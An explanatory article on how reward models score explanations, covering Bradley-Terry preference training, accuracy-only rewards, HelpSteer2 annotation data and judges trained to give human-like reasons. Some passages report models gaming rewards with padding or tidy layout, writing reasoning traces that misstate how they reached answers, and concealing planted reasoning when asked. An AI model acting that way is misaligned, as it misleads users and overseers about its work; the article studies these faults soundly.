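# Rewarding explanation quality in language model answers

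## How a reward model scores an answer

A language model can give a correct answer alone or with reasons that a reader can follow and check. Developers who want the reasons have to reward them during training, usually with a reward model. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for better answers. Developers use this number to train another language model, called the policy, or to choose among several answers that the policy has already written.

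Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that made ChatGPT's release a success. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. None of these steps specifically addresses the reasons an answer gives, so whether training rewards a good explanation depends on which features of an answer affect its score.

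A small arithmetic question shows how much room that leaves. A shop cuts an $80 price by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. What does the item cost now? Here are five answers a policy might give:

- Terse: "$75."
- Well-reasoned: "A 25% cut takes $20 off $80 and leaves $60. The 25% rise applies to $60, so it adds $15. The price is now $75."
- Padded: "Price changes like these come up all the time in shops, and it pays to take them one at a time. Here we have a price, then a cut, then a rise, and both of them matter. Once we have taken both changes into account with due care, we arrive at the final price, which is $75."
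- Right for a wrong reason: "A 25% cut and then a 25% rise always costs the shop $5, so $80 becomes $75."
- Fluent but wrong: "The price goes down by 25% and then up by 25%. The two changes are equal and opposite, so they cancel, and the price is back at $80."

The correct price is $75, so four of the five answers get it right. Only one has a sound explanation, by which we mean the reasons the answer gives the reader. The padded answer has three sentences but gives no reason. The $5 rule works at $80 but fails at other prices, because the same two changes take $10 off a price of $160.

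### From preference pairs to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a labeller preferred. The labeller may be a person or another model. Labelling interfaces often offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly keep only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Pairs are popular because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Comparing answers is also often easier and more reliable than scoring them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

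Most reward models turn pairs into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a reward model gives the well-reasoned answer 2.0 and the terse answer 1.2 (made-up scores). The gap is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the well-reasoned answer. An older form of the formula gives each item a positive strength, and an item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking e^r as the strength, where r is the score, gives 7.39 for the well-reasoned answer and 3.32 for the terse one, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 3.32) is again about 0.69.

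Developers usually build the reward model by attaching a small layer to an existing language model. The layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Training then adjusts the whole model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) across the pairs. If the labeller picked the well-reasoned answer, the loss on this pair is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. The loss is 1.17 if the labeller picked the terse one, and training makes a larger correction in the other direction.

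The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 7.0 and 6.2 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning on its own and is not the probability that the answer is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes this point about reward models generally. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that developers should judge a reward model by its accuracy and calibration on pairs it was not trained on, and by what happens when they use it.

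Correctness can be lost even earlier, during labelling. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. A labeller might see a bare "$80" next to the fluent answer about cancelling changes, both of them wrong. The labeller may reasonably pick the fluent one because it at least gives some reasoning, and the reward model then learns from a pair in which the preferred answer contains a false explanation.

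### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The policy writes n answers, the reward model scores each, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second learned network, and limits how much one update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

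A fault in the scores does more harm in training than in best-of-n selection, because training changes what the policy writes instead of only picking from what it already writes. The score approximates what people want, and a policy trained hard enough to raise it will produce text that scores well without being good. Developers often slow this down by subtracting a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

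### Why the score is hard to interpret

Suppose two hypothetical reward models are trained on a single pair, in which the well-reasoned answer beats the terse one. One model learns to give higher scores for sound steps, and the other for length. The table shows their scores, with a simple check of the final answer for comparison.

| Answer | Final-answer check | Pays for sound steps | Pays for length |
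|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Well-reasoned | 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Right for a wrong reason | 1 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fluent but wrong | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Both reward models score the well-reasoned answer 0.8 higher than the terse one, so they both predict the labeller's choice with probability 0.69 and have the same loss on that pair. However, best-of-five selection would pick the well-reasoned answer with the first model and the padded one with the second. The second model also scores the wrong answer above three correct ones, including the well-reasoned answer that the labeller chose.

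Real training sets hold many thousands of pairs, and in some of them the sounder answer will not be the longer one. But training still pushes the model towards rewarding length instead of soundness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a Bradley-Terry reward model may give more weight to detail or politeness if most of the winning answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, even on questions where neither matters.

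The error need not always favour longer answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives the scores of one reward model, built on the language model Qwen3-32B, for answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" alone scored highest. "It is Rome" scored lower, and so did "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", although it is true. That ranking seems sensible for a question with a one-word answer, but it is weak evidence about questions where the reader needs reasons. A reward model that ranked answers to the price question the same way would score "$75." highest.

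In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrite answers to try to find out which property earned a score. A language model proposes properties that might explain why a reward model scored one answer above another. The researchers then test each proposal in both directions. Adding the property to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower that one. Across three reward models, proposals from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time. Proposals from smaller models trained on the outcomes of such tests passed 38% to 48% of the time. A clumsy rewrite can make a correct proposal fail, so these figures probably understate somewhat how often the proposals are right. Even so, the obvious reason for a high score has a good chance of being wrong. A generative reward model writes out an assessment before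 its verdict, so developers at least have something to read.

### Rewards that check only the final answer

When a question has a known answer, developers can check the result instead of using a learned reward model. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. Fixed rules determine whether an output is correct, and the reward is binary. For example, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) uses an accuracy reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

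Good writing is very unlikely to raise an answer's score on such a check. The fluent answer about cancelling changes gets 0, and the other four get 1.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct answer gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2. The update strongly discourages the wrong answer and encourages the other four equally, including those with filler or the false $5 rule. If all five answers had said $75, each normalized reward would have been zero, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

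So the reward does not stop the explanation from getting shorter or harder to follow. Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Aryabhata 2*, saw it get shorter while training a model to help students prepare for Indian entrance examinations in science and mathematics. In early experiments with an accuracy reward alone, the model often finished its reasoning, gave a correct answer and stopped, without explaining enough for the student.

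Their remedy multiplies the accuracy reward by a format reward, one factor of which depends on the number of characters in the visible answer. Fewer than 100 earn 0, 100 to 249 earn 0.6, 250 to 499 earn 0.8, and 500 or more earn 1.0. A second factor keeps the visible answer in proportion to the whole output. On the length factor alone, the terse answer to the price question gets 0, the well-reasoned answer (110 characters) gets 0.6, and the padded answer (about 270) gets 0.8. The length rule stops the model from answering only "$75.", but it scores filler the same as an explanation of equal length.

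Developers can also train what Lambert calls an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that an answer is correct. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this probability can be interpreted on its own. But the training label depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and in the standard version developers copy that label onto every token of the solution. Every token of the false $5 rule would therefore be labeled correct.

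### Explanations, reasoning traces and faithfulness

Rastogi and colleagues had to split each output into two parts before they could reward the student's part. The first is the reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer, which many products hide from the user. The second contains the explanation. A policy can write a page of careful arithmetic in its trace and still show the reader a terse answer, such as "$75."

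The trace is also not a dependable record of how the model reached its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that some providers show only a paraphrased summary of it. The same study examined 697 visible traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them (62%), the answer could not have come from the visible reasoning. In some, the model described a procedure without doing any arithmetic, and in others it accepted a number that had appeared before the counting began.

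Explanations in such cases lack faithfulness, meaning that they don't reflect what actually led the model to its answer. Being faithful is different from being convincing or valid. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that reasoning text can lay out a valid path to the solution that is not the computation the model performed. Suppose a policy has seen the $80 question many times, recalls $75, and then writes out the two steps through $60. The explanation is correct and the reader can check every line, but it is unfaithful. Conversely, if a policy really did cancel the two percentages, its fluent wrong answer is a faithful account of a mistake. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes both combinations and cites studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive when the answers were wrong.

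A reward model that reads only the question and the answer cannot measure faithfulness, because the same text gets the same score whatever computation produced it. Asking the policy afterwards how it reached its answer may not help much either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted reasoning in models' traces, which changed the outputs. When asked to explain the change, the models did not mention the planted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

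Other tests use the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. They had five language models predict how each of 18 others would answer a slightly altered question, first without the model's explanation of its original answer and then with it. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, so they do carry information about the model. This conclusion held when the researchers used reasoning traces instead. But for the models whose rates the study lists, roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

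One of those came from GPT-5.2. In the scenario, a car would hit four men unless it swerved into four women. The model chose to go straight and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

These were yes-or-no judgements about patients, incomes and moral dilemmas, so the percentages may not carry over to worked solutions in mathematics, but the method does. If we change the price to $160 and ask again, a policy that works through the two steps will answer $150, and one that relies on the $5 rule will answer $155.

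## Setting the standard and collecting human judgements

People who label answers for a reward model need to know what counts as a good explanation. That depends mostly on what the reader wants it for.

### What the explanation is for

Four people might ask what the $80 item costs now. A shopper wants to know what to pay. A shop assistant suspects the till is wrong and wants to check the price. A student wants to learn how to apply one percentage change after another. The shop's owner is deciding whether to cut the price for a sale and raise it again afterwards.

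| Purpose | Reader | What the best answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a fact | Shopper | $75 |
| Letting the reader check the answer | Shop assistant | The $60 price after the cut, and the $15 rise worked out on $60 |
| Teaching a method | Student | Both steps, and the reason the changes don't cancel: the rise applies to a smaller price than the cut did, so any item ends up at 0.75 × 1.25 = 93.75% of its old price |
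| Supporting a decision | Owner | The item ends up $5 cheaper than before, and getting back to $80 would take a rise of a third |

The well-reasoned answer from the previous section suits the shop assistant. A student could follow both steps and still not see why a 25% rise fails to undo a 25% cut. The owner could follow it too, but would still have to work out how large a rise restores the old price.

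For the shopper, "$75." is the best of the five answers. A terse answer should also be rated best when the reader can easily check the result another way, or when the prompt asks for only the answer. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset of rated answers from Nvidia, gave its annotators an example. The prompt contains a paragraph about a song and asks whether it includes any religious comments, yes or no. "No" gets 4 out of 4 for helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets 3, although both get full marks for correctness.

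Few questions make their purpose plain. A shopper and a student could both type "What does the item cost now?" An annotator who pictures the shopper will prefer the short answer, while one who pictures the student will prefer the well-reasoned one, and neither is mistaken. Developers can avoid this disagreement by stating who the reader is and what the answer is for at the top of the annotation form.

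### What OpenAI has published about length and reasons

A developer's general policy can leave open whether annotators should prefer the terse or the well-reasoned answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. The first version, from May 2024, had a default on length, which *Introducing the Model Spec* lists as "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". An annotator could cite that line in favour of either answer.

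OpenAI (2024) also discussed a case much like ours, in which a user asks for code without other context and the model can either add an explanation or return only code that runs. In principle, the right choice follows from the aim of being helpful, but OpenAI thought that it was hard to derive in practice and that a model could not sensibly work it out each time. It also argued that users benefit from a consistent default.

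OpenAI has revised the document several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 18, 2026 revision removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning models and clarified how a model should handle false premises. OpenAI also updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 to give fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses.

Developers who build on these models can adjust verbosity. OpenAI gives three reasons to control length: longer outputs cost more, take longer to arrive, and may contain irrelevant text. Only the last has much to do with explanation quality, since the first two are reasons to give even the student the bare answer "$75."

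A default like this is useful when nobody knows what the user wants, but it is too general for annotators, who have to decide whether a specific sentence belongs in an answer.

### Questions for annotators

Once the form names a reader and a purpose, we can ask four questions about the explanation:

- Are the stated steps valid? If not, which is the first false one?
- Is a step missing that this reader needs?
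- Is anything superfluous for this purpose?
- Can this reader follow it?

An explanation can do well on one question on the annotation form and badly on another. The answer about cancelling changes is very easy to follow, but its central step is false. The $5 rule is short and clear and happens to produce the right price. If the form had a single box for "good explanation", an annotator who liked the clear writing could tick it for both.

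The first question also needs a "no steps given" option. The terse and padded answers contain no steps, so an annotator who can choose only "valid" or "invalid" might well mark both valid. The question about superfluous text separates these two answers, since the padding gives the reader nothing to check.

Whether text is superfluous depends on the reader, not on its length. A sentence on why the percentages don't cancel would help the student but slow down the shopper. So annotators should mark the text that could be cut, instead of rating the length of the whole answer.

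### Separate ratings in HelpSteer2

HelpSteer2 is probably the best-documented attempt to split quality into parts. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users share their conversations. About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the responses. They were not programmers, so Wang and colleagues left out prompts that required coding.

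Each annotator saw the two responses to a prompt one after the other and rated each from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is the overall quality of the response.
- Correctness covers false statements and also missing information.
- Coherence covers clarity, consistency and repetition.
- Complexity runs from language a child could understand to the language of an expert.
- Verbosity runs from the shortest possible reply to a very long or detailed one, given what the user expects.

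Annotators also ticked boxes for faults such as incorrect information, irrelevant information, missing key information, repetition and contradiction. At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the response. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed best.

The table shows the agreement between annotators and each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements much more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

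| Attribute | Agreement at first | Agreement in the final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

Agreement rose partly because the instructions became clearer, for example on how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. But the researchers also deleted ratings that disagreed and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others, excluding about half of all annotations. The final figures therefore measure agreement only among the ratings that were kept, and a new group of annotators would probably agree less.

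The correlation of 0.943 means that differences in rated correctness account statistically for about 89% of the variation in rated helpfulness (0.943² ≈ 0.89). Some of this may come from the procedure, because the same person gave both ratings and the correctness scale also penalises missing information. Many of the responses also contained errors, which would dominate any overall rating. We therefore learn little from this figure about whether people find a terse or a well-reasoned answer more helpful when both are fully correct.

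Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness in the new data, down from 0.256 in the original HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues welcome the change because a reward model trained on the new data is less likely to learn that longer answers are better. Length could still have affected individual ratings, though. If annotators preferred long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, those preferences would roughly cancel out in the overall correlation.

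The verbosity scale is also a poor measure of padding, because annotators had to rate a long response as verbose whether its length came from repetition or from insightful detail. In the instructions' example of a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and explains the reason is verbose. The boxes for irrelevant information and repetition are closer to what we need.

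### An overall preference with written reasons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides direct comparisons of the same pairs of responses. After rating both responses, each annotator chose one of seven options and wrote a justification. Six of the options run from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with scores of −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The seventh is that neither response is valid. The researchers left out a tie option because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

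Annotators had to judge responses on four criteria, in order of priority: following the prompt's instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Helpful explanations counted in a response's favour under clarity, and unnecessary verbosity counted against it. If two responses tied on everything else, annotators were to choose the shorter.

These rules settle some of our comparisons easily. The terse answer beats the fluent wrong one by the widest margin, because only the terse one is correct. It also beats the padded answer, which adds only needless words. Comparing the terse answer with the well-reasoned one is harder. One annotator might decide that the two steps in the well-reasoned answer make the price clearer and choose it. Another might find nothing lacking in "$75.", treat the answers as tied and choose the shorter one.

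Wang and colleagues took the three most similar scores for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They excluded about 10% of the pairs from training because even these three scores were too far apart, and another 22% because the average rounded to zero. Suppose two annotators picture the shopper and slightly prefer the terse answer, while a third pictures the student and slightly prefers the well-reasoned one. Their scores are −1, −1 and 1, so the average rounds to zero and the pair is excluded.

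This filtering raised agreement from 0.489 to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. It makes sense if annotators disagreed because they were careless or the difference was trivial. But it also removes pairs on which they disagreed about the purpose, and those pairs could teach a reward model when to explain. Stating the purpose beforehand might keep some of them.

The annotators' justifications, which averaged about four sentences, give some idea of what they considered. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the topics in each one, and it found correctness in 61%, coherence in 30% and verbosity in 24%. Annotators discussed whether a response was logically sound in only 10%, and how well supported it was in 13%. The prompts were general, so a set of worked problems might have produced more comments on logic. Developers who want judgements about reasoning should probably still ask for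 them directly.

### Should developers collect ratings or preferences?

Ratings and preferences mostly agree. In the HelpSteer2 data, preference scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings. But preferences can capture differences that a five-point scale misses. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response.

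Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A model trained to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and one trained to predict all five ratings scored 92.4. The best Bradley-Terry model that started from scratch, trained with more weight on pairs with a stronger preference, scored 92.7. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the helpfulness model scored 93.7.

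This is a good reason to collect both kinds of data, but a weak reason to collect separate ratings of each attribute. The reasoning part of RewardBench compares correct with incorrect answers to mathematics and coding questions, so a reward model could do very well on it without being able to tell a terse answer from a well-reasoned one.

The better argument for separate ratings is that developers can decide later how much each attribute should count. HelpSteer2 searched for the weights that gave the best RewardBench score and, for its smaller model, settled on 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. A longer answer therefore lost points unless it gained enough on the other attributes. A developer building a tutor could choose different weights without collecting the data again, whereas an overall preference already reflects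 the annotator's own weights.

Careful guidelines do not guarantee short answers either. When Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train a version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, its average response on one benchmark grew from 1,729 to 2,200 characters. They think the extra text is meaningful, because the model's score on a second benchmark, which corrects for length, rose from 38.1 to 57.6. Another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, judged the responses on the second benchmark, and the researchers warn that it may not be strong enough to judge such responses well.

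### What sways annotators apart from quality

The order of the responses may slightly affect annotators' judgements. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or people may have favoured the response they read last. Showing each pair in both orders to different annotators would separate these explanations.

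Tone is harder to deal with. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity and asked people to judge them. People preferred the more assertive outputs. Assertiveness also distorted their judgements of errors, so having annotators rate errors separately does not fully solve the problem. The researchers also found early signs that RLHF may make models disproportionately assertive.

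They also concluded that overall preferences give too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. This can be true even though correctness nearly determined helpfulness in HelpSteer2, because the HelpSteer2 ratings record what annotators believed to be correct. Annotators could consistently reward perceived correctness and still miss errors that a confident answer makes less obvious. They might not mention the tone either, since only 0.3% of the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference discussed how authoritative or assertive a response was. The $5 rule is worded with this kind of confidence, since it says that the two changes "always" cost the shop $5.

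Irrelevant technical detail can have a similar effect. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena with explanations and asked how satisfying each explanation was. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* reports that good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones only restated the finding. Half of each kind also contained neuroscience that added nothing to the reader's understanding. The first of the three experiments had 81 participants with no background in the subject.

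These novices found the bad explanations more satisfying when they included irrelevant neuroscience, but adding it did not make the good explanations more satisfying. According to *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom*, a review of this research, the result was the same for students in an introductory cognitive neuroscience class. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins later found that neither the length of the explanations nor the jargon accounted for the effect.

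Some researchers doubt that neuroscience has any special power to persuade. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate an early result by McCabe and Castel, who tested whether pictures of the brain made people more likely to believe a scientific claim. These failures cast doubt on the effect of pictures, but they are much weaker evidence against an effect of irrelevant text.

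People's taste in explanations has other weaknesses. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites studies in which people preferred explanations that were longer, gave more causes, or added an empty label for the phenomenon. It also notes that feeling that one understands something often has little to do with whether the explanation is accurate.

The padded answer to the price question is much like Weisberg's bad explanations. It repeats that the price was cut and then raised, but never connects these changes to $75. Adding a phrase such as "by the compounding property of percentages" would give no further reason, but might make the answer more satisfying to some annotators. Anyone can redo this sum, so the effect may well be smaller here than in the experiments, which used psychological phenomena that novices could not easily check. The effect is a greater worry for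 questions that annotators cannot answer themselves.

The annotation form should not ask how satisfying or convincing an explanation is. It seems sensible to have annotators solve the problem first when they can, then examine the steps, and give an overall preference last. HelpSteer2 asked annotators how confident they were in each correctness rating, which lets developers send doubtful cases to someone with more expertise.

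### A completed form

The form below is for the shop assistant, who can work out a percentage and wants to check the price. It compares the padded answer with the one that has the right result but wrong reasoning.

| Question | Padded | Right for a wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | Yes | Yes |
| Are the stated steps valid? | No steps given | No. The $5 rule is false: at $160 the loss is $10 |
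| Is a needed step missing? | Yes: the $60 price and the $15 rise | Yes: the $60 price and the $15 rise |
| Is anything superfluous? | Yes: everything except "$75" | No |
| Can the reader follow it? | The sentences are clear, but there is no reasoning to follow | Yes |
| How confident is the annotator? | Very | Very |
| Which answer is better? | Better (2 on the scale from 1 to 3) | |
| Why? | Neither answer lets the assistant check the price, but the padded one contains nothing false | |

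If the developer kept only the preference, a Bradley-Terry model would learn from this pair to score the padded answer higher. The other rows show that annotators preferred the padded answer even though it explained nothing. The developer can then leave the pair out, or have annotators compare each of these answers with the well-reasoned one.

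## Training a reward model to judge for the right reasons

The completed annotation form records a preference and the reasons for it, but a Bradley-Terry model is trained only on the preference. Developers can make more use of the reasons by changing the reward model's output, which can be a single score, a score for each of several attributes, or a written judgement.

### One score, several scores or a written judgement

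Developers can't tell from a reward model's single score whether the model has learned to reward sound steps. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) argues that compressing many judgements into one number also makes a reward model more likely to rely on length or formatting.

With separate attribute scores, a developer would at least see low correctness next to high clarity for the fluent answer about cancelling changes. But once the developer combines the scores with weights, as in HelpSteer2, a high score on another attribute can offset a low score for correctness.

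*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives weights for combining comparisons on separate criteria. For code and science questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. For general questions, they are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, in the same order. Suppose we compare "$75." with the fluent wrong answer. The terse answer is more correct, the fluent one seems more complete and clearer, and they tie on following instructions. The terse answer wins by 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 under the science weights, but loses by 0.25 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.10 under the general weights.

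Attribute scores don't show which step in an answer is false. A generative reward model, or judge, can write out the error, such as "the $5 rule fails at $160", and a developer can check it. It can also raise a point that no attribute covers. But its written reasons may have had little influence on its verdict, and it can give credit to answers that contain no real reasoning.

### A right verdict for a bad reason

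One question in Sun and colleagues' data is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A divides by the speed of light and gets the correct answer, 6.62 hours. Response B divides by 3,600 instead of multiplying and gets about five minutes.

The researchers show two judgements from Qwen3-8B that both prefer A. The first points out the conversion error. The second calls the five-minute result "factually correct" and prefers A partly because it uses the standard rounded speed of light. Anyone who relied on the second judgement would believe something false, yet training that checks only the verdict would reward both equally.

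A judge that guesses between two answers is right about half the time, so one correct verdict is weak evidence of good judgement. A judge can also do much better than guessing by relying on length or a tidy layout, and a policy could then learn to exploit that reliance.

Lai and colleagues call a correct verdict with unsound reasons "spurious correctness". Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, loosely call it "deceptive alignment". The term usually means that a model behaves as its developers want during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. A judge that has learned to favour tidy layouts need not have any such goal.

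### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* aims to measure how many of the reasons people gave for a preference also appear in a judge's rationale. Most of its researchers work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, and a different group created HelpSteer2.

The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a dataset of expert preferences with written reasons. GPT-5 split the experts' comments on each comparison into single, specific reasons and removed duplicates and vague remarks. The researchers kept comparisons with three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.37. They checked 93 of the lists of reasons by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

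The judge has to list its reasons, most important first, before it gives a verdict. Another language model then compares this list with the list of human reasons. It gives each human reason a score from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the judge's reasons covers it. A vague match scores 0, so "the code has a logical error" doesn't count unless the judge locates the error.

Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Suppose people preferred the well-reasoned answer over the terse answer, "$75.", for two reasons: the terse answer omits the $60 price, and it omits the $15 rise. A judge might give only one reason, that the terse answer "leaves out the working". Without the one-to-one rule, the judge could receive credit for both human reasons.

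The matching that gives the highest total counts. For N comparisons, the formula is:

Rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (S_k / H_k)

Here S_k is the highest total score that a one-to-one matching can reach in comparison k, and H_k is the number of human reasons. The formula measures how much of the human list the judge covered. It doesn't subtract anything for false reasons, so a judge could improve its score by listing as many reasons as possible. Wang and colleagues therefore had every model give the same number of reasons during testing, such as five.

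The main example is a request for advertisements for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The experts preferred response B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. The table shows which of the experts' reasons each model found.

| Experts' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves out the name Tips | Missed | Found |
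| A uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

Of the experts' four reasons, o3-mini gave none and scored 0%, while o3 gave three and scored 75%. The reasons o3-mini did give included response B's emoji, its clearly labelled options and the claim in its heading that the advertisements were under 100 characters. The model accepted that claim without counting the characters. The experts' last reason is a fault in the response they preferred, and o3 received credit for mentioning it.

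Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar gap. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The result depends little on which model does the matching. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 instead of the Qwen model to compare the lists, the scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983). This is reassuring about the matching, but it doesn't test whether the experts' lists were good.

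### Rewarding reasons as well as verdicts

Wang and colleagues then trained judges to give reasons like the experts'. The training reward is the average precision of the judge's reasons if its verdict is correct, and 0 otherwise.

To calculate average precision, we go down the judge's list and, at each reason that matches a human one, work out what fraction of the reasons so far have matched. We add up these fractions and divide by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match. The fraction is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42.

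The judge would have scored (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50 if it had put the same two matches first and second, but only (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or about 0.16, if it had put them fourth and fifth. It therefore scores higher when it puts important reasons first. If its verdict is wrong, it scores 0 whatever reasons it lists. Training on verdicts alone would have given all three lists a reward of 1 when the verdict was right.

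The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons, because the reward did not depend on the verdict.

One weakness is that a false reason reduces the reward only if it comes before a match, so a judge can add an invented fault at the end of its list without penalty. The limit on the number of reasons, which would discourage this, applied only in testing.

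The table compares judges trained on verdicts alone with judges trained on verdicts and reasons. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences between answers without being misled by style. JudgeBench has harder comparisons that require knowledge and logical reasoning. The scores on these two benchmarks are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the larger of the two models the researchers trained.

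| Measure | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 16.8% | 25.3% |

Both accuracy scores were the highest of the models the study compared. Most of the improvement came from chat, code and knowledge questions. In mathematics, the larger model gained nothing on JudgeBench and lost 0.4 points on RM-Bench, where it was already at 95.9%. The smaller model gained 3.1 points in mathematics on RM-Bench and 12.5 on JudgeBench.

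Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before this training. Rewarding reasons raised it to 37%, while rewarding only verdicts lowered it to 21%. So a judge can agree with people more often while giving fewer of their reasons.

On the creative-writing test, which used different annotators and was further from the training data, consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. The main benefit on unfamiliar material was avoiding the decline caused by training on verdicts alone.

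After training on verdicts alone, the share of the judges' reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding reasons cut it to almost zero. The human lists probably account for some of that drop, because GPT-5 had instructions to keep only faults, so praise could hardly ever match anything.

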